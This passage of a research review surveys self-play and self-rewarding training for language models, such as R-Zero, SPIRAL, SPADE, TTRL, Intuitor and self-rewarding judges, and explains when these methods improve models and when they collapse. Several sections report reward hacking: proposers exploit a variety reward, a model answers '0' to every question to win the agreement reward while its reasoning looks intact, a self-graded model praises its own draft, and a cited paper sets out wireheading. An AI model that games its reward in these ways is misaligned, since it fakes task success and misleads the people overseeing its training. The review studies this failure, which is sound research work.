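where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. It is 0.5 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, 1 when p is 0.5, and 0 when all the answers agree. A penalty for similar questions in the same batch keeps the challenger from repeating itself.

*R-Zero* raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.5 points on maths benchmarks and 7.5 on general ones. Huang and colleagues also report that, after three rounds, scores on the general benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter version and by 3.7 for a smaller model, OctoThinker-3B.

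The weakness is that the challenger receives the highest reward for questions on which the solver's answers are split, where the most common answer is least reliable. Suppose the solver answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, makes the same mistake 50 per cent of the time and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 10 per cent. The challenger receives the full reward of 1, the mistake becomes the label, and training makes the correct answer less likely.

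If labels come from the solver's own answers, more of them can be wrong in later rounds, even as the solver improves, because the questions get harder. *EvoVid* (2026), a similar system for questions about videos, measured accuracy against answers derived from GPT-5.4. The untrained solver got 33.0 per cent of the first round's questions right, 19.0 per cent of the second's and 13.5 per cent of the third's. The solvers from the three rounds did better on their own round's questions, but accuracy still fell from 35.5 to 23.5 to 22.0 per cent.

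Later variants mostly change how questions are chosen. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the question writer untrained and searches for questions that score well. Both still take their labels from solvers' answers.

### SPIRAL: text games

In a two-player game, the opponent sets the difficulty and the rules determine the winner, so training needs neither a proposer nor labels. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, each side receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

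The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win means less for that player. The program therefore keeps a running average result for each game and side, and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

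Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across eight benchmarks of maths and other academic questions rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7.

Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play. A model that trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its benchmark scores levelled off. In self-play, a model won about 51 per cent of games against its own recent versions throughout training, so the games stayed challenging.

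Liu and colleagues think models learn habits from the games that also help in maths, such as working through cases one by one. GPT-4.1 found this habit in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions late in training, which suggests but doesn't establish that the habit came from the games. Models that had already received further training gained much less than the base models. An instruction-trained Llama gained 2.0 points and a model trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of the base models' gains may therefore be ability that ordinary further training would also have brought out.

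### SPADE: writing the whole environment

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own games, whereas SPIRAL's researchers had to choose them. As the designer, the model writes a complete environment as a Python program, including what each action does, when the episode ends and what earns a reward. The same model is also the agent that learns to act in that environment.

The designer also writes a hint that gives a key insight but not the answer. The agent plays some episodes with the hint and some without, and the estimated regret is its average return with the hint minus its average return without it. In one generated task about audio, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35. Regret is near zero if the agent succeeds without the hint or fails even with it. Absolute Zero's reward is the same for an impossible task as for one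 that the solver could manage with a hint, because both have a success rate of 0.

In practice, regret makes up only 40 per cent of the designer's reward. The other 60 per cent is a difficulty score, which is highest when the agent wins 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

On eight benchmarks of maths, science, code and puzzles, these were the average scores of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

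| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Environments engineered by people (RLVE) | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or designer training | 40.5 |

About four-fifths of SPADE's gain came on four test sets of computer-generated puzzles, which are fairly similar to the training games. Scores on two competition maths tests rose by only about 1 point each. In a separate run with simulated software tools, the model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

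The designer bases each new environment on one of 15,000 outside documents on maths and science. Without them, the designer once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues cite similar results from Ivison (2026), whose proposer settled on a few nearly identical programs. Drawing on outside text worked longest as a remedy. Rewarding variety worked only for a while, because the proposer learned to exploit that reward too.

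SPADE also lets the model write the program that gives the reward. For games, the automatic checks before training test only whether this program is valid and runs. A program that passes can still reward the wrong behavior, as the hand-written rewards for CoastRunners and driving did.

### Filtering tasks can matter more than the reward

Researchers have often treated collapse in these systems as a problem with the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the reward with changing the filter that decides which tasks enter training. The main task was Absolute Zero's deduction puzzle, with Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

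The solver was also trained with two different rewards. One was based on whether an answer matched the interpreter's output. The other didn't use the interpreter, and gave each answer a reward equal to the fraction of answers in its group that were the same. If 10 of 16 answers are "4", each of those 10 receives 10/16 whether or not 4 is correct, and if all 16 give the same wrong answer, each receives 1.

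The table gives accuracy after training on Python and on a very simple programming language the researchers designed for comparison. The ranges cover two versions of the proposer's reward.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Interpreter | Below 1% | 50–58% |
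| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

The model learned under every reward when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed when it was off, even when the interpreter checked the answers. The proposer had started writing programs with unpredictable outputs, such as ones that depend on the order in which Python stores a set. A solver can reason correctly about such a program and still be marked wrong.

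Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but in the simple language the interpreter's reward prevented collapse without a filter, although the model learned little or nothing. Programs in that language give the same output every time they run. The filter also needs the interpreter, so the successful agreement runs still depended on an outside check. R-Zero has no interpreter to filter its questions this way.

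Small leaks in the filter did damage that was hard to see. Using the agreement reward, the researchers let through a random share of the programs that should have failed:

| Failed programs admitted | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5 per cent, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44, so someone watching only the test score would have had little warning. An average over several kinds of test responded even more slowly and was still above its starting level at 40 per cent.

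Even a strict filter doesn't keep the model improving indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the tasks already there. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. A position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, also recommends bringing in outside material, which SPADE does by using documents.

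### Self-play from random networks

All these systems start from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the human writing in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Their generator and learner both start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner trains to predict each next byte. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the system doesn't need to filter out broken ones.

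Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest of all and teach nothing. The researchers instead measure whether a sequence would teach the learner more of what it has been managing to learn. In simplified form, the reward is

r = |g · (θ_past − θ_now)|.

Here θ_now are the learner's current parameters, θ_past are its parameters from halfway through the training so far, and g is the gradient of the prediction error. Training moves the parameters against g to reduce that error. The full version also weights each parameter by the size of the training algorithm's steps.

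Suppose the learner has two parameters, and training has raised the first by 2 and left the second unchanged, so θ_past − θ_now is (−2, 0). Training on a sequence with gradient (−3, 0.5) would raise the first parameter further, and the reward for that sequence is 6. Training on a sequence with gradient (0, 3) would change only the second parameter, and the reward is 0. A sequence the learner already predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its reward is also 0.

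By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci numbers and several other mathematical sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly written programs, about as many as the generator would write in 160,000 rounds.

The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, sound, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell predictably as computation C increased, following

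L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the level at which improvement stops. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above E. Published values for models trained on real text are between 0.048 and 0.099.

No amount of self-play can teach the learner facts about the world, so E is higher than it would be with real data, and performance can be worse even when α is similar or larger. In a test with 1 million parameters, the learner needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 8 for blind guessing and 7.75 after training on random programs. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among programs, so that they no longer measured anything, the learner needed 5.96 bits. Most of the improvement on text therefore came from other parts of the method. On images, shuffling the rewards removed most of the improvement.

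The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of SPADE's largest. Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training, for example from 588 million to 421 million tokens on a set of small images. That saving doesn't count the computation spent on self-play, and the difference in error was small by the end of training.

### What people still supply

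The table compares the five systems on four things that people would otherwise provide.

| System | Proposer's reward | Task format | Judge | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Hand-written | Three kinds of Python puzzle | Python interpreter | Needed |
| R-Zero | Hand-written | Questions with comparable answers | Removed; the solver's most common answer | Needed |
| SPIRAL | Removed; no proposer | Three chosen games | Rules of the games | Needed |
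| SPADE | Hand-written | Environments in Python | Written by the model | Needed |
| Self-play pretraining | Hand-written | Predicting a program's output | The program's actual output | Removed |

Absolute Zero removes only the need for people to supply problems. SPADE also removes the fixed judge and most of the limits on what a task can be, but it relies on human-written documents for ideas. π-Play relies on human writing too, since its examiner writes questions from Wikipedia searches.

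In methods that keep a reward for the proposer, designing it is still partly trial and error. Cowsik and colleagues chose theirs after trying several at small scale. They also set the learning rates and a few other settings by checking which worked best on real text and DNA, so they used some human data to choose how to train the system, even though it trained on none.

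## Models that grade their own answers

R-Zero takes its labels from the solver's most common answers. Other methods also base rewards on the model's own output, but use human-written questions that have no answer key. The reward may depend on how often the model's answers agree, how confident the model is, or what score it gives its own work. All of these rewards have raised models' scores, at least for a while, but none directly measures whether an answer is right.

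### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, let a model practise on test questions without seeing the answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and a program takes the most common one as the label. The program then keeps 32 of the answers for training with GRPO, and the reward for an answer y is

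r(y) = 1 if y matches the label, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the right answer to one question appears in 60 per cent of the samples. On another question it appears in only 40 per cent, while a single wrong answer appears in 45 per cent. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Question | Answer | Share of samples | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 60% | 1 | +0.82 |
| First | All others | 40% | 0 | −1.22 |
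| Second | Right | 40% | 0 | −0.90 |
| Second | Most common wrong answer | 45% | 1 | +1.11 |
| Second | All others | 15% | 0 | −0.90 |

Training makes the right answer more likely on the first question and less likely on the second. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

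Collecting more votes doesn't help with the second question, where the model's most likely answer is wrong. With 64 samples, the right answer would still come first about 31 per cent of the time by luck. With 1,000 samples, that falls to 4 per cent, so the larger vote picks the wrong answer more reliably. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate sampling error from error caused by a wrong majority in the model itself. They reduce the effects of sampling error, but a wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information.

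Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, still improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Its average over three maths tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although its GPQA score fell slightly. The model had trained on the same questions it was tested on, but training on one test also raised its scores on the others. After training, a smaller model's single answers scored more than 20 points higher than its majority vote had before training. The majority vote improved along with the model, so the model wasn't limited to copying its original majority answers.

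At the start of training on the AIME, the vote picked the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. When the vote was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the one it had picked, so they correctly earned 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it the main reason the method works on hard questions.

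That 92 per cent overstates the quality of the rewards. When the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong too. If none of the answers to a question is right, a correct answer key would give them all 0 and the model would learn nothing, whereas rewards based on the vote train it to repeat a mistake. The improvement must therefore have come from the questions with correct labels, or from habits that helped on all the questions.

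### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence instead, in a method called Intuitor. At each point in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, then averages over the answer:

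self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p).

Here p is the model's set of probabilities and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.05, and 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43. GRPO uses this score as the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards. These are its scores, in per cent, on two maths tests and two coding tests:

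| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On maths, models trained with the vote as the reward did about as well as those trained with the answer key, and models trained with confidence as the reward did slightly worse. The confidence-trained models did best on code, even though all the training problems were maths. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the confidence reward covers the whole answer rather than only the final result.

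The reward works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Where it doesn't, training makes the model more certain of its mistakes.

### The model as its own judge

For open-ended requests, the model can simply mark its own work. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this at Meta with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters:

1. The model writes several answers to an instruction.
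2. The same model, now prompted to act as a judge, scores each answer.
3. A program forms pairs from a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer. If the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1, for example, it might pair the 4 with the 1.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. The new model does both jobs in the next round.

After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, two leading models of the time, on AlpacaEval 2.0, and it also became better at grading answers. But AlpacaEval's judge is another language model, and both judges may give high scores to answers with the same faults. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a higher score on an exam with known answers would be.

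A model that controls its own reward might also learn to write whatever earns a high mark. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting set out formal conditions under which an agent scores higher by controlling its reward than by doing the task.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own scores if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, as most people are with a crossword. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation–verification gap as the average quality of a model's answers after the model filters or reweights them by its own scores, minus the average quality before.

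Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. As a judge, it accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 per cent right,

for a gap of 17 points, and training on them can improve the model. If it accepted 60 per cent of both, half of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, but it must accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

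Voting can be seen as a kind of verification. On the question where 60 per cent of the answers are right, a large vote is almost always right, so the gap between the vote's accuracy and a single answer's is about 40 points. On the one where 45 per cent of the answers agree on a wrong answer and 40 per cent are right, a large vote is almost always wrong, and the gap is about −40 points.

Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to pretrain the model. They found little or no gap on factual questions, as one would expect, since a model that can't recall a date has no easier way to check it. Repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds. Each round trains the model to give answers that reflect what it knows as a judge, which leaves less of a gap for the next round to use.

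Outside information can help a model grade its own answers. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) get one answer per prompt from a stronger model, and the small model uses that answer as a guide to rank its own attempts. This is much cheaper than having the stronger model grade them.

### Random rewards that raised scores

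Rising scores don't prove that a model has learned from its reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose anyway:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
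| Correct format only | 13.8 |

On average, a random reward favours no answer over any other, so its useful effect on the model's behaviour is surprising. The researchers attribute this effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. A probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11 per cent before it reaches 1, so a 20 per cent limit never stops it from rising, but does restrict how far it can fall. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

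Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and these solutions tend to be right. Even training with uninformative rewards raised the share of its answers that used code from 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this useful habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

On this model, a random reward produced about four-fifths of the gain from majority voting. Majority voting added about 6 points over the random reward, and even rewarding correct answers added only 8.

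Before training, Zuo and colleagues' smaller maths model got 26 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 36 per cent of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main problem. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71 per cent were right. Much of that improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer within the limit.

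Voting does seem to improve models more than random rewards do. Test-time reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1's score on MATH-500 from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the larger gains with Qwen, because random rewards did so little for Llama models. To show that a model learned from a new reward, researchers should compare that reward with a random one in several model families.

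### When the model learns to agree with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on the majority vote for longer. The model improved at first. Then its reward and its divergence from the original model suddenly jumped, and its accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. It had learned to give the same answer every time, which maximizes the reward because every answer then matches the majority.

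*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from such a model, Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's sampled answers to each question agreed.

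A model rewarded for matching its own most common answer earns 0.3 on average if its honest attempts at a hard question agree 30 per cent of the time. It can earn 1 without solving the question by answering 0 to everything.

A less extreme version can appear earlier. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, the model's agreement with the voted answers rose much faster than its accuracy.

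According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), confidence rewards concentrate the model's probability on a very small set of tokens, and this collapse also affects other tasks. By contrast, a model that collapses under majority voting mostly keeps its reasoning intact but puts a wrong answer in the box at the end, so its scores on coding and general knowledge barely change. Someone who checked only those scores, or skimmed the reasoning, could easily miss the problem.

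A model trained with Intuitor can also get worse late in training while its self-certainty continues to rise. In one example from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), the model's average certainty was 8 per cent higher at the end of training than at its best point, but its answer was wrong even though it had repeatedly checked its work. Because the reward is an average, a high score can hide a few very uncertain tokens, and the reasoning may fail at one of them.

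In both cases the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models. To know when to stop training, a developer still needs some questions with known answers, though labelling these is far less work than labelling the whole training set.

### Other models and tools

Several newer methods try to prevent the collapse. TTRL-Guard, covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. According to the survey, this can only reduce the problem, because the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

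*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) has several separate models provide rewards for one another. It uses models of different families and sizes, and rewords the questions for each, to make them less likely to share mistakes. If two models each make a particular mistake 20 per cent of the time, independently, both make it only 4 per cent of the time. But models trained on much the same text will have some mistakes in common, and will still reward each other for those. Average gains were between 3.0 and 8.6 per cent on seven text benchmarks.

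*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking candidate answers with tools before the vote, so that a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common one. This works where a tool can test the answer, but the method then relies partly on an external checker again.

### Self-play for a single problem

In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), a model generates easier problems that are related to a hard one and that it can check. It trains on these before it attempts the hard problem, which avoids the need to grade answers to the hard problem itself.

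One of their target problems gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, how large a common divisor it can share with a group of K numbers that includes it. With the list 4, 6, 8 and 9 and K = 2, the answer for 6 is 3, because 6 and 9 are both divisible by 3. The proposer wrote problems that teach the steps:

- find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list;
- count how many numbers in the list each divisor divides;
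- for each number, find its largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list.

The last of these is the original problem in another form.

The proposer invents each problem by first writing a program that solves it, then a matching problem statement and test inputs. As in Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter supplies the expected outputs. The solver earns 1 if its own program passes all the tests, and the proposer earns most when the solver succeeds half the time, as in R-Zero. "Without a verifier" in the paper's subtitle therefore refers only to the target problem, since the invented problems still have an outside check.

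The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems that the model solved sometimes, but less than 70 per cent of the time. Training with no check on the target problem raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, with most of the gain in the first ten steps.

A form of majority voting that groups programs by their outputs did slightly better than self-play when the right solution was already the most common. When the right solution was the second most common, voting did much worse and fell behind self-play. When it was third or lower, voting couldn't find it at all, while self-play still sometimes did. Unlike rewarding the majority answer, practising on other problems can therefore correct a wrong majority.

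The method barely improved results on problems that the original model solved at most 10 per cent of the time. It also needs a separate training run for every target problem, and the proposer can drift towards problems that earn reward without helping. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest trying the method in other areas with suitable tools, such as simulators and databases.

### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

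All these methods give the model criteria, even if only loose ones. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in October that left the criteria to the model. Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, and chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. In half of the 60 runs, the request for a reward told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the request only asked for a grade.

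Training encouraged the kinds of answer that the model then rated highly. It didn't directly encourage high ratings, because the model's rating reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number.

Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some wrote that they had human-like feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One kind wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Some called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China. One learned to praise its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" worth full marks.

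GRPO probably amplified small, arbitrary differences in the model's grades. If a model grades 15 of its 16 answers to a prompt 8 and the other 9, the higher-graded answer gets an advantage of +3.87, even if the extra point was arbitrary. Training then makes similar answers more common, and no outside signal corrects the model.

The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. But many had also started saying "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong also gives results without the models that did this excessively. Zhong calls the work a toy project rather than a thorough investigation, and didn't test most of the design choices, so it isn't clear which ones produced the variety. Zhong adds that the welfare of a model this small probably doesn't matter morally, though nobody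 understands the question well.
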